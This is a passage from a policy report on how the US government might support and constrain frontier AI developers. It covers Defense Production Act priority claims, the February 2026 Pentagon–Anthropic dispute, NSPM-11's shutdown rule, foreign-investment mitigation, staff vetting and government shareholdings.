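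Officials would have to use allocation to reach the rest of the cluster. One form of allocation in the Commerce rules, the "set-aside", makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that officials expect to place, which is close to what a priority clause would do. But the rules allow allocation only when priority orders can't meet the need or would disrupt the economy severely and for a long time.

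Officials can't use the Act to take ownership of a cluster or a set of weights. The original Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense. Most developers would also object to an order to sell a copy of the weights, because they sell access to their best models and don't supply the weights to anyone.

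The government has also used the Act to collect information. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 relied on Title VII to make AI companies report on their training activities, red-team results and model weights. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. A later president could use the same power to require some of the reports that the government would otherwise have to negotiate for in a support agreement. The Act keeps most of this information confidential. The maximum fine for refusing to provide it is $10,000. H.R. 7688 would raise that to $100,000, which is still very little for these companies.

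### The February 2026 threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms and threatened to use the Act if it didn't. The Pentagon had originally agreed to a contract that prohibited the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But in January, Hegseth had ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

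Whether the threat was lawful depends on what the Pentagon wanted, and Rozenshtein separates the possible demands. If the Pentagon had wanted the same Claude that other customers get, only sooner, the law would clearly have allowed it, which was not in dispute.

The government was more likely to demand Claude without the contractual limits. It could argue that this is the same product because the weights are identical and only the terms of sale differ. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. The regulation lets a supplier insist on its regular terms unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, and the allocation power lets the president attach whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein concludes that this broad language arguably favors the government. That's a fair reading, but it isn't very reliable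 because courts have had so few chances to interpret the language.

A demand to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies believe the DPA lets them order products a company doesn't ordinarily make, but the text doesn't clearly give them that power, and the Supreme Court has become skeptical of officials who claim vast powers under vague statutes. The government's best argument is that the DPA counts the development of a critical technology as a "service". Rozenshtein compares such a demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a judge rejected in one case. The FBI had a weaker legal basis, though, because it relied on a general law about court orders, while Congress wrote the DPA specifically to compel production.

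The Pentagon didn't carry out the threat, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026), and its reasons are unclear. It instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a penalty that didn't require anyone to settle what the Act covers. The two approaches were also hard to combine, as Rozenshtein had pointed out, because officials would have been calling the same technology both dangerous to the military and essential to it.

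Rozenshtein thought the threat only had to be credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior, whether or not it would hold up in court. Anthropic kept its limits, but a developer that relied on the Pentagon for security support might have given in.

Congress has not ruled out another such threat. On March 4, Rep. Sam Liccardo of California proposed an amendment to stop the Pentagon from retaliating against developers over safeguards (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). It failed in committee, with support following party lines. One Republican called it "out of place" in a bill that usually has bipartisan backing, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker points out that using the Act to remove a company's safeguards would itself be an extraordinary act of technology regulation. For now, a developer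 that wants protection from such a demand must get it by contract.

### NSPM-11's rule against switching models off

In June 2026 the administration made part of its position in that dispute general policy. Section 2(c) of NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or prevent its use. Agencies must also make sure that no company can "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. It's unclear whether a company may keep the ability to switch a system off if it needs approval before doing so. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) suggests that it may, but a strict reading of the memorandum could allow approval only for modifications.

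The rule covers what a company *could* do, so it is much stricter than a promise to keep the service running. A developer can always turn off a model that runs on its own servers. To comply fully, the developer would probably have to put the weights on machines that the government controls. The agreement should require at least as much security for that copy as for any copy the government holds for testing.

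The rule can also delay security fixes. If a developer finds a flaw that lets outsiders take over the model, the repair may count as a material modification, and the flaw would then stay open until somebody approves the repair. The agreement could approve urgent security fixes in advance, provided the developer reports each one within a day. It should also name an officer who can authorize a shutdown at any hour, because an AI agent that starts attacking the wrong network can do a lot of harm while the developer looks for someone to ask.

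Section 3(b), the termination rule, backs this policy with the threat of lost contracts. It also covers subcontractors, so a developer can't avoid it by selling through a cloud provider. A single refusal probably doesn't amount to the repeated "pattern of conduct" that the rule requires, but the memorandum doesn't define the phrase.

Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements. A developer should therefore ask for its own definition before signing, such as "Enforcing a usage limit that the agency has accepted in writing is not conduct inconsistent with NSPM-11." If the agency refuses, the developer will at least know before the contract starts that they disagree about which usage limits the developer may enforce.

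### Drafting a priority clause

The United States already has a program that works much like a priority clause. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from the early 1950s, airlines pledge aircraft to the military for emergencies and in return can compete for its peacetime transport business. In the program's first seventy years, the military called up the aircraft only three times, for the Gulf War, the invasion of Iraq and the evacuation of Kabul. An AI version could read:

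"The developer shall give the agency priority on up to 20% of its computing capacity for up to 60 days if the Secretary certifies in writing that a listed emergency began within the past 90 days and that the government cannot get the computing power it needs in time from its own facilities or by ordinary purchase."

The trigger matters most. The clause needs to list specific events, such as an armed attack on the country, a cyberattack that disables critical infrastructure, or an epidemic, because a trigger of "a national emergency" would always be met. The 90-day limit stops officials from relying on an emergency that began years ago. The requirement to try other sources first should matter more over time, because NSPM-11 also calls for a plan to build secure government computing facilities for advanced AI.

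A cabinet secretary, not the office that wants the chips, should certify the emergency, because a secretary is senior enough to be cautious and can still act within a day. If the evidence is classified, the developer may not be allowed to see it, so the secretary should also have to send the certificate to the relevant committees of Congress within a week.

Giving the government priority on a percentage of a developer's chips works better than giving it priority on a fixed number, because clusters grow quickly. Many developers rent much of their capacity from cloud companies, and their contracts may not let them share it with others, so the clause should cover only capacity the developer has the right to share. It should also let the developer choose which chips to give up.

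In many emergencies the government will want fast answers from an existing model rather than bare chips, for instance to find and repair weaknesses in thousands of pieces of software. The clause should therefore offer priority on the model first, and bare chips only if that isn't enough. Secret and Top Secret work also needs SL5, so officials couldn't run it on the chips at most sites, such as a cluster that reaches only SL3. A claim on chips therefore fits best where the government has helped to build a site secure enough for its own work.

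The clause should limit claims to a total of 60 days in any twelve-month period. Without an annual limit, officials could start a new claim the day after the old one ended. The clause should also state that the agency approves the return of the chips when a claim ends. Otherwise, a developer that takes them back could be accused of preventing the use of a system that the military depends on.

The parties could set the price at the average that customers paid for comparable capacity in the 90 days before the emergency, plus the cost of moving displaced customers elsewhere. Using earlier prices is fairer to the government because demand may jump once the emergency begins. Three days' notice should be enough for access to a model, and ten days' notice for bare chips. Developers regularly save the progress of training runs, so with ten days' notice they can stop a run without losing much work.

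Giving the government priority may delay a developer's service to other customers, which is easy to overlook. Section 707 protects a supplier that complies with an order under the Act, but a contractual promise to put the government first isn't such an order. In 1976, a federal appeals court accepted that the protection could cover an aircraft maker that delivered airliners late after informal requests to put military orders first, but relying on that case would be risky for a developer. The developer could instead have the agency issue a rated order whenever the agency uses the priority clause, or write the government's priority into its contracts with customers. The second method would still work if the Act had lapsed.

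The last term should prevent a repeat of February 2026: "Priority changes only the order in which the developer serves its customers. It does not change the model, its safeguards, or the usage policy in force when the parties signed." The agency can also promise to use the clause before it asks for an order under the Act, but no agency can sign away the president's power to use the Act.

### What a claim would cost

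Suppose a developer has a cluster of 100,000 chips, with 60,000 training a new model and 40,000 serving customers. The government claims 20% of the cluster for 60 days. That is 20,000 chips for 1,440 hours, or 28.8 million chip-hours. The government pays $3 per chip-hour, while the developer earns $5 per chip-hour from customers. Each day that the new model is late costs the developer $10 million. All these numbers are illustrative.

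| | Chips taken from customers | Chips taken from training |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | $144 million | None at first |
| Delay to the new model | None | 20 days |
| Cost of the delay | None | $200 million |
| Government payment | $86.4 million | $86.4 million |
| Developer's net loss | $57.6 million | $113.6 million |

A 90-day training run that loses a third of its chips for 60 days finishes 20 days late. At the rate METR estimated in November 2026, the length of task that the best models can complete grows by about 13% in 20 days. Some training runs can't continue on fewer chips without a lot of reengineering, and if this one had to stop altogether, it could be up to 60 days late.

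With these numbers, the developer would take the chips from its customers. If a day's delay cost it less than $7.2 million, it would delay its own work instead. The government can't easily tell from outside which option costs less, which is a good reason to leave the choice to the developer. The example also shows why a fair price per chip-hour may not cover the developer's real loss. The parties could agree on a higher price or accept that the security support pays for the difference.

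The clause's long-run cost depends mostly on how often officials use it. If there is a 5% chance of a claim in any year and the chips come from customers, the expected loss is about $2.9 million a year, which is small next to, say, $40 million a year of security support. If the trigger were loose enough for officials to make a claim every year, the loss would be $57.6 million a year, more than the support was worth. A developer should therefore bargain much harder over which emergencies allow a claim than over the price.

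### Whether to agree in advance

The main reason for a clause is that emergencies are a bad time to negotiate. In February 2026, Anthropic had three days to respond to a threat based on a law whose reach was unclear. With a clause, the developer knows the most it can lose and what it will receive, and its investors and customers can plan for it. Officials know whom to call and don't have to argue about whether a training cluster is for the developer's own use. They can also rely on the clause if Congress lets the Act lapse again.

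The case against a priority clause is that it could make seizure routine. An official who wants to force a company to give up its chips today has to defend an unusual use of the Defense Production Act, perhaps in court. With the clause, the official would only have to issue a certificate and contact the company. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the Act itself was made to mobilize industry for war but has become a general tool for presidents of both parties to intervene in the economy. If all five frontier developers signed the same clause, a single emergency could let the government claim a fifth of each company's computing power at once.

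The airlift program is some evidence that use of the clause needn't become routine, since it has had only three call-ups in seventy years. But airliners are useful to the military mainly when it has a lot of people or cargo to move, whereas a frontier model is useful to nearly every agency every day. Officials will therefore be tempted to use the clause more often. The trigger and the annual limit have to restrain them, and they can do that only if the secretary who signs the certificate takes the list of emergencies seriously.

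Officials should also treat the two kinds of priority differently. The government can already get priority on existing models through a rated order, so a developer gives up little by promising it and gains a clear statement that its usage limits still apply. A developer gives up more by promising priority on training chips, which the Act may not provide without an allocation order. Officials should ask for it only when they provide substantial support, such as helping to build a secure site, and should expect some developers to turn down the support rather than agree.

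## Limiting foreign investors and vetting staff

Guarded buildings and test attacks help protect a model from outsiders much more than from people with legitimate access. An investor with a board seat may learn where the developer keeps its weights and what the last inspection found. A lender can ask for information before it renews a loan, and a cloud company may run the machines that hold the weights. An employee with the right login can copy them. If any of these people or companies answers to a foreign state, that state may get what the subsidy was meant to protect.

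### Four steps for foreign owners

The United States already limits foreign influence over defense contractors through a system called FOCI mitigation (FOCI stands for foreign ownership, control or influence). Under the federal rule, in eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a company is under FOCI if a foreign interest could direct its affairs in a way that exposes classified information or harms classified work, even if that interest has never used the power. The company can't get access to classified information until it agrees to measures that address the problem.

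The measures for foreign owners come in four steps. *Mitigation Agreements*, from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), gives examples that show roughly where each step begins.

| Step | When it applies | What the foreign owner keeps | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner can't elect a director (a Briton with 10%) | Its shares and votes | A formal promise to keep the owner away from secrets |
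| Security control agreement | The owner can name a director but doesn't control the company (a Danish firm with 25%) | A voice on the board as well | At least one outside director whom it has cleared |
| Special security agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | A minority of board seats and a direct say in the business | Three cleared outside directors |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The owner effectively controls the company | The investment, and a veto over a few major decisions | Three cleared citizens who vote the owner's shares |

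The steps depend on what an owner can do, so the percentages are only examples. An owner with 10% and a contractual right to a board seat belongs on the second step, not the first.

A company under a special security agreement may also need a "national interest determination" before it sees Top Secret material and some other sensitive categories. If another agency controls the information, that agency has to agree. The director of national intelligence controls much of the information about foreign hackers that a developer would want, so a developer under such an agreement might wait a long time for useful warnings.

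Proxy agreements and voting trusts avoid that problem because the owner gives up nearly all control, though it can still veto a sale of the company's main assets, a pledge of its stock, a merger, a dissolution or a bankruptcy filing. The company must be able to survive as a business without the owner, which would be difficult for a developer that relies on its foreign parent to pay for the next training run.

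These rules protect classified information, and a commercial model's weights normally aren't classified. A support agreement would have to extend the rules to cover them, with a clause such as "The developer shall exclude foreign holders and their representatives from model weights, training code, security plans and inspection findings."

### Outside directors

An outside director must be a US citizen living in the United States, with a security clearance and no previous ties to the company or its foreign owner. The outside directors and the directors who are cleared company officers form a government security committee. The committee oversees secrets and export-controlled technology, and checks visits and electronic communications between the company and its owner. The government meets with the committee at least once a year. Special security agreements and proxy agreements expire after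 five years.

According to DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, outside directors must act in the company's best interests, but consistently with national security. They don't represent the government in the way a director appointed to look after a state shareholding might. Their two duties can conflict. If moving a model to a safer data center would delay its release by a month, an outside director has to weigh the added security against the delay.

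Few people do this work. PolicyRisk's *DoD Updates Form to Keep Secrets Safe from Foreign Snoops* (2026) reported that about 256 people a year fill out the government's questionnaire for nominees and the officials who nominate them. Probably only a handful of them know how to secure a training cluster. A support agreement should let the developer propose candidates and give the agency a deadline, perhaps 30 days, to approve or reject them.

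Foreign lenders and customers can also influence a company without owning shares. Holland & Knight (2024) notes that contractors must report large foreign contracts, and that a board resolution may be enough to deal with foreign debt. The rule's other remedies include ending a loan, finding more domestic customers, or separating the staff who do the sensitive work. A Defense Department proposal of May 2026 would extend FOCI mitigation to companies with unclassified contracts above $5 million, according to ISI, which publishes guidance for defense contractors.

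### How investment screening differs

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. A 2018 law also lets it review smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor would get a board or observer seat, non-public technical information, or a say in important decisions. The committee can impose terms, and the president can block a deal or undo one that the committee hasn't cleared.

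The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can act on a foreign investment whether or not the company wants anything from the government. But it reviews particular transactions, and its jurisdiction mostly excludes ordinary loans and supply contracts. Mitigation of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) covers the whole company for as long as it holds a clearance. A developer could therefore get CFIUS approval for an investment and still need a security control agreement because of that investment.

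Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to both foreign and British buyers. They must notify the government and get its approval before acquiring more than 25% of a company in one of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. A deal completed without approval is void. Ministers can also review purchases of smaller stakes that bring material influence, and of assets such as intellectual property.

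A support agreement should cover what both systems can miss. It could require 30 days' notice before the developer takes a large foreign loan or gives a foreign investor a board observer seat or technical information. A publicly traded developer can't know in advance who will buy its shares, and US securities rules generally require holders to disclose a stake only when it exceeds 5% of a class of voting shares. For those purchases, the agreement should instead require the developer to report a foreign holder promptly after learning of it.

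### Who has invested

Sovereign funds own part of at least three leading American developers. GIC, one of Singapore's state investors, led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 with the investment firm Coatue (GIC, 2026). It co-led the next round in May, in which Abu Dhabi's MGX and Singapore's Temasek were significant investors (GIC, 2026). Qatar's sovereign fund has joined three successive rounds since September 2025, Zawya reported. GIC planned to stay invested after Anthropic's November stock market listing, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026).

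The sovereign funds' stakes are harder to find, but the size of each round gives a rough upper limit. The May round raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so its investors together bought about 6.7% of the company. Investors in the February round bought about 7.9%. Each fund therefore probably holds a few percent at most.

Anthropic's voting rules further reduce foreign investors' influence. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes for the other directors. No outside shareholder could elect a director through its shares alone, so a board resolution would probably be a sufficient safeguard for a foreign fund without special rights.

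Anthropic's largest outside stakes belong to American companies. In November the filing projected 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Their shares generally carry no votes, which lets Anthropic take their money without giving them control. But the shares generally gain votes when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a support agreement should cover resales to foreigners.

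Amazon's stake also shows why a cap needs a precise definition. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported in October that Amazon's stake was capped at 12%. That is hard to reconcile with a projection of 14.7% unless the two figures count shares differently. A condition that sets a cap should therefore state whether the cap applies to votes or to all shares, and whether options and convertible debt count toward it.

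OpenAI relies more visibly on Gulf money in its latest round. Investors from the United Arab Emirates, including MGX, were to be the largest backers, according to Now Finance's *阿聯酋成為OpenAI新一輪集資計劃最大投資者* (2026). OpenAI had cut its target from as much as $30 billion to at most $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Emarat Al Youm's *«أوبن.إيه.آي» تنجز صفقة تمويل بـ 11 مليار دولار* (2026) reported that the company closed the first $11 billion in early November. Even the full $20 billion would buy only about 1.6% of OpenAI. Japan's SoftBank, by contrast, put its stake at about 11% at the end of 2025.

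Abu Dhabi is also an OpenAI customer. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reported four agreements there, including work for the state investor Mubadala. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reported that MGX has also backed xAI. None of this is evidence that a Gulf investor has misused its position, but an official who looked only at OpenAI's shareholders would miss the customer agreements.

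### Europe's rules for funded computing

The European Union attaches ownership rules to some public funding. Under the 2021 regulation for its Digital Europe Programme, which helps pay for supercomputers and AI projects, a company's eligibility can depend on who controls it as well as where it is based. An American company's subsidiary in Paris can therefore count as foreign.

In computing and AI projects, the programme can admit foreign-controlled companies only if they guarantee to protect Europe's essential security interests. In cybersecurity projects, it can exclude them. The guarantees resemble FOCI mitigation, while the exclusion works like a cap on foreign ownership set just below control. The French developer Mistral has American minority investors but would probably still qualify as long as none of them controlled it.

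### A worked example

Suppose an American developer worth $200 billion wants to raise another $20 billion. A Gulf sovereign fund owns 8% and has an observer seat, which lets it attend board meetings but not vote. A foreign cloud company owns 15%, can name one of the seven directors, and stores some of the developer's weights. Americans own the other 77%.

The fund can't elect a director, so its stake would probably require a board resolution. Its observer would have to leave whenever the board discussed security, or give up the seat. State ownership counts against the fund, and officials could ask for more than these measures. But the fund's state ownership wouldn't make the developer state-controlled under the Energy Department's purchasing rules. *904.7101 Definitions* bases state control on whether a foreign government can influence the choice of the company's officers, its directors or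 a majority of its board.

Because the cloud company has a right to a board seat, the developer would need a security control agreement, with at least one outside director. If the cloud company gave up the seat and swapped its shares for non-voting ones, a board resolution might be enough. But neither change would protect the weights on the cloud company's servers. The developer would also have to move them or use hardware that prevents the cloud company's staff from reading them. If the developer couldn't operate without this supplier, officials might decide that the contract gave the supplier effective control and ask for a special security agreement.

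To keep their ownership percentages, the fund would have to buy $1.6 billion of the new shares and the cloud company $3 billion. The table compares stricter rules with insulating the two investors.

| Rule | Fund's stake afterward | Cloud company's stake afterward | Shares others must buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulation, and both keep investing | 8% | 15% | $15.4 billion |
| Insulation, but the fund declines to invest more | 7.3% | 15% | $17 billion |
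| No new money from either | 7.3% | 13.6% | $20 billion |
| Caps of 5% and 10%, with forced sales | 5% | 10% | $33 billion |

The caps more than double the amount that other investors have to buy. If those investors paid even 5% less per share, the developer would give away about $950 million of value in the new round. That amount would fund a security control agreement costing $10 million a year for 95 years.

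### Caps or insulation

The best argument for capping foreign investment is that rules insulating a developer from its investors can't remove the influence of money. If the developer needs an investor for its next funding round, executives may avoid upsetting that investor without being asked, even if the investor attends no meetings. Outside directors would then have no conversation to record. A cap reduces that dependence, and officials can check it more easily than they can check whether a boardroom rule works.

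A shareholder with 8% doesn't normally get access to the weights, and its government's hackers can attack the developer whether or not it owns shares. Caps on foreign ownership also encourage investors to use loans and supply contracts instead, which can bring as much influence. Caps can also cost developers a lot of funding, because the industry raises tens of billions of dollars at a time. A developer may well turn down free red teams to keep Gulf investment.

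Insulation therefore seems the better default, along with a complete ban on investors controlled by a short list of hostile states. Caps make sense when a large investor is also an essential supplier or lender, since a boardroom agreement does little to reduce that dependence. They should apply to new investment first, because forced sales made up $13 billion of the $33 billion in the example and officials can order them later if insulation fails.

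### Vetting staff

Employees have more direct access to model weights than shareholders do. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets. Google had hired him in 2019, and he began uploading its files to a personal account in 2022. A background check at hiring might have found nothing, so developers need to keep vetting employees after hiring them and monitor what they copy.

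The vetting help that NSPM-11 offers could include the counterintelligence checks that companies can't do themselves, but the memorandum doesn't specify whom agencies would check or who would decide. A condition could limit the checks to the people who need them:

"No one may receive access that would let them copy model weights until the agency has completed its check and reported no unresolved concerns."

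Vetting might cover 200 people in a company of several thousand. The agency should answer within a fixed time, say 45 days, and the developer should decide what happens with the person's job.

Even a good vetting check will mostly flag innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose one employee in a thousand is a spy, and the check catches 80% of spies but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among a thousand employees, it would flag about 50 innocent people and, on average, 0.8 spies, so fewer than one in 60 of those flagged would be a spy. A flag should therefore lead to an interview and perhaps temporary limits on access, and the employee should have a right to appeal to someone outside the office that raised it.

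Requiring full security clearances would disrupt developers much more, since only citizens can get them. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top researchers working in the United States, 37% had earned their first degree there and 38% had earned it in China. These figures are a rough proxy for birthplace, and they don't reliably show citizenship or the makeup of frontier developers' staff. If 80 of the 200 people with access weren't citizens, and each took six months to replace, the developer would lose 40 person-years of work.

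Some researchers excluded by vetting would take their knowledge abroad. The United States stripped the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of his clearance in 1950 and let him leave in 1955 for China, where he led the missile program. Excluding a suspect can help a rival country more than keeping him on and monitoring him would. Citizenship is also an unreliable test of loyalty. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who badly damaged American intelligence, were both citizens with clearances.

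US immigration law bars most employers from preferring citizens over refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A citizenship rule that appears only in a memorandum might not qualify for this exception, and a developer could be sued for following it. An agreement can avoid much of this problem by requiring checks on individuals for specific foreign ties and approval from two people before anyone copies the weights, regardless of citizenship.

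## Giving the government shares, vetoes or seats

FOCI mitigation places outside directors on a company's board to keep foreign owners away from secrets, but these directors don't represent the government. A government that helps protect a developer may want its own representative on the board, or part of the company. Since 2025, the US government has taken stakes or rights like these in a steelmaker, a chipmaker and a mining company. In 2026, both a senator and OpenAI proposed that it take shares in AI developers.

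### Six forms of control

Unlike a director, a board observer has no vote. A reserved veto is a contract term that requires the company to get the government's consent for listed decisions. A golden share puts such vetoes into the company's charter, often with the right to appoint a director. Common equity means ordinary shares, which usually carry votes at shareholder meetings and a right to part of the profits. A government with a majority of those votes can usually choose the board.

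The table gives the usual position in American companies, though a contract or charter can change much of it.

| Form | What the government learns | What it can stop | Whose interests the holder must serve | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Board papers and debates, unless the board asks the observer to leave | Nothing | The government's, within the limits of a confidentiality agreement | On the contract's end date |
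| Director | Nearly everything the board sees | A decision on which the other directors are closely split | The company's and all its shareholders' | When the term or the right to appoint runs out |
| Reserved veto | Plans for the listed decisions | The listed decisions | The public's | On the contract's end date |
| Golden share | The same, plus board papers if it comes with a seat | The listed decisions | The public's for the veto, the company's for the director | When the charter provides, which may be never |
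| Common equity | What other shareholders learn | Very little with a small stake | Its own | By sale |
| Majority | Nearly everything, through the directors it elects | Nearly everything | Its own, but it must treat other shareholders fairly | By sale |

Common equity comes after the golden share because it can grow into a majority, although a small block of shares gives less control than a golden share. A golden share is harder to ignore than a veto in a contract because it is written into the company's charter. A decision that violates the charter is generally void, whereas a breach of contract lets the government sue.

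### The golden share in US Steel

Britain began using golden shares in the 1980s to keep a say in state companies it was privatizing, according to Fortune (2025). The first American one dates from June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel. CFIUS had found that the purchase threatened national security, so the president could block it, and the companies agreed to his terms.

The government received one preferred share, which has no economic value and never expires. It can appoint one director and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Between the Lines of the U.S. Steel Golden Share* (2025), approve two others. US Steel also needs the government's consent to change its name, move its headquarters or cut the nearly $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest by 2028. S&P Global (2025) reported that the company can't close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before June 2027,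 or any other plant before June 2035, apart from temporary shutdowns and disasters.

While Donald Trump is president, the power to consent belongs to him by name, or to someone he chooses. Under later presidents it passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. In November 2025, Trump gave the consent power to William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, and the board seat to David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President*). Kimmitt's agency also investigates whether foreign companies sell steel too cheaply in the United States. Kimmitt can therefore veto US Steel's decisions and influence how much protection it gets from its competitors.

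The government needed its golden share in US Steel within three months. In September 2025, the company said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, then reversed course. *Harvard Law Review*'s *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* describes this as a use of the veto. But in a statement quoted by TribLive, the White House credited "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". A threat leaves much less of a record than a formal veto, so shareholders and Congress may never learn how often officials threaten to use one.

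The law review article defends golden shares as more flexible than fixed rules, because the company can try to talk the government out of a veto, but concedes that they may only rarely be the right solution. For an AI developer, the flexibility would help with decisions nobody can foresee, such as a merger with a cloud company. It would be less useful for protecting weights, where a fixed rule against moving them abroad is clearer for both sides. The legal basis for the US Steel terms also wouldn't carry over to most security support. Those terms rest on the government's power over foreign takeovers, and it has no such power over a developer that is merely accepting threat warnings.

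### How Intel's grant became a shareholding

The Intel deal of August 2025 is the most relevant precedent for security support because the government converted money it had already awarded, part of it for secure production, into an ownership stake.

In November 2024, Intel signed a CHIPS Act grant agreement with the usual payments by milestone. It also had an award under Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for defense and intelligence. By August 2025, the government had yet to pay $5.7 billion of the grant and $3.2 billion of the Secure Enclave award. *The Shareholder President*, a law review article, recounts that President Trump had just called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive over alleged ties to China. On August 22, Intel agreed to issue shares to the government in return for the remaining money. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), its filing to investors, described the shares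 as compensation for the payments and "a condition to the [Commerce Department's] willingness to permit" them.

The government was to get 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of Intel, at an average of $20.47 each, which was below the market price. It received 274.6 million of them when Intel got the CHIPS money. A third party holds the other 158.7 million in escrow until Intel receives the Secure Enclave payments. If some of that money never arrives for any reason, including the government's own failure to pay, the government still gets half of the matching shares for free. If none of it arrived, that would be about 79 million shares, worth $1.6 billion at the agreed $20 each.

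The stake comes with no board seat. The government has to vote as Intel's board recommends, except on a few matters such as a proposal that would harm the company's relationship with the government. It could not sell its shares for a year, and after that it can sell them only through broad offerings to many investors. It also received five-year warrants, rights to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but it can use them only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its contract chipmaking business. The warrants discourage Intel from selling that business, but they don't give the government a veto over a sale.

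In exchange, the government gave up most of the conditions on the CHIPS grant. Five days later, a further filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), listed the conditions removed: the remaining milestones, the government's share of any unusually high project profits, and workforce rules beyond what the law requires. The limits on expansion in certain foreign countries, research with certain foreign entities, dividends and share buybacks remained. The Secure Enclave program also kept its own terms. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, so the grant had supported some of the work it was meant to fund. But the government now mostly holds shares in Intel, with no guarantee that the company will build the particular factories the government wanted.

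A developer with a security grant could face the same demand halfway through, when leaving would be most expensive. It should ask for this sentence at the start:

"The agency shall not make any payment or service already promised under this agreement depend on the issue of shares, warrants or governance rights."

The clause would help most with payments due on fixed dates. It would help less with threat warnings, because an agency can always claim it has less to report. The clause also can't stop the developer from agreeing to a new deal under pressure, as Intel did.

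The legality of the Intel deal is still uncertain. No statute called for it, and Intel warned investors that a court or a later government could find it unauthorized. The company also warned that other agencies might try to convert their own grants into shares, and that foreign governments might impose new restrictions on a business that made 76% of its sales outside the United States. At least one shareholder has sued over the deal, though The D&O Diary notes that the case may be decided on conventional procedural points.

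### MP Materials

The government invested new money in MP Materials, which mines rare earths and makes magnets from them, and agreed the ownership terms at the outset. In July 2025 the Defense Department bought $400 million of preferred stock that it can convert into common shares, and agreed to buy up to $350 million more. Together with a ten-year warrant, its initial holding could become about 15% of the company. *Inside the MP Materials Deal*, by Mason, Sainz and colleagues, describes the rest of the package: a $150 million loan, a guaranteed minimum price for ten years, and a promise that buyers will take all the magnets from a planned factory.

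MP Materials needs the department's consent to nominate a foreign citizen to its board or to make certain deals involving its shares or assets. It also had to end its share buybacks and stop selling to certain foreign trading partners. A government might want similar limits on an AI developer, and they do not require a government director on the board.

The department is now the company's investor, lender and guaranteed source of demand. Before enforcing a term strictly, it has to consider the effect on its own shares, its loan and its supply of magnets. The deal also relies partly on Title III of the Defense Production Act, and the company warned investors that someone might challenge this "unconventional use".

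### Proposals for AI developers in 2026

By February 2026, the U.S. government had direct stakes in 12 private companies, according to *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* (Lincicome, 2026). The idea of adding AI developers came partly from OpenAI. In April, the company proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give citizens a share of AI's growth, and American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* cites reports that OpenAI might donate equity to start it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already been privately suggesting a government stake to officials.

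Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June with the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would put a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A commission would use the voting shares to block decisions it thought harmful, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Sanders had also called for equal representation on each company's board. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

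The bill may give the government less than half of each company, depending on how officials calculate the tax. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* points out that companies would have to pay the tax in newly issued shares. If a company with 100 shares issues 50 more, the government owns a third of the 150 total. To give the government half, the company would have to issue 100. With a third of the votes, the government would usually need other shareholders' support to change the board.

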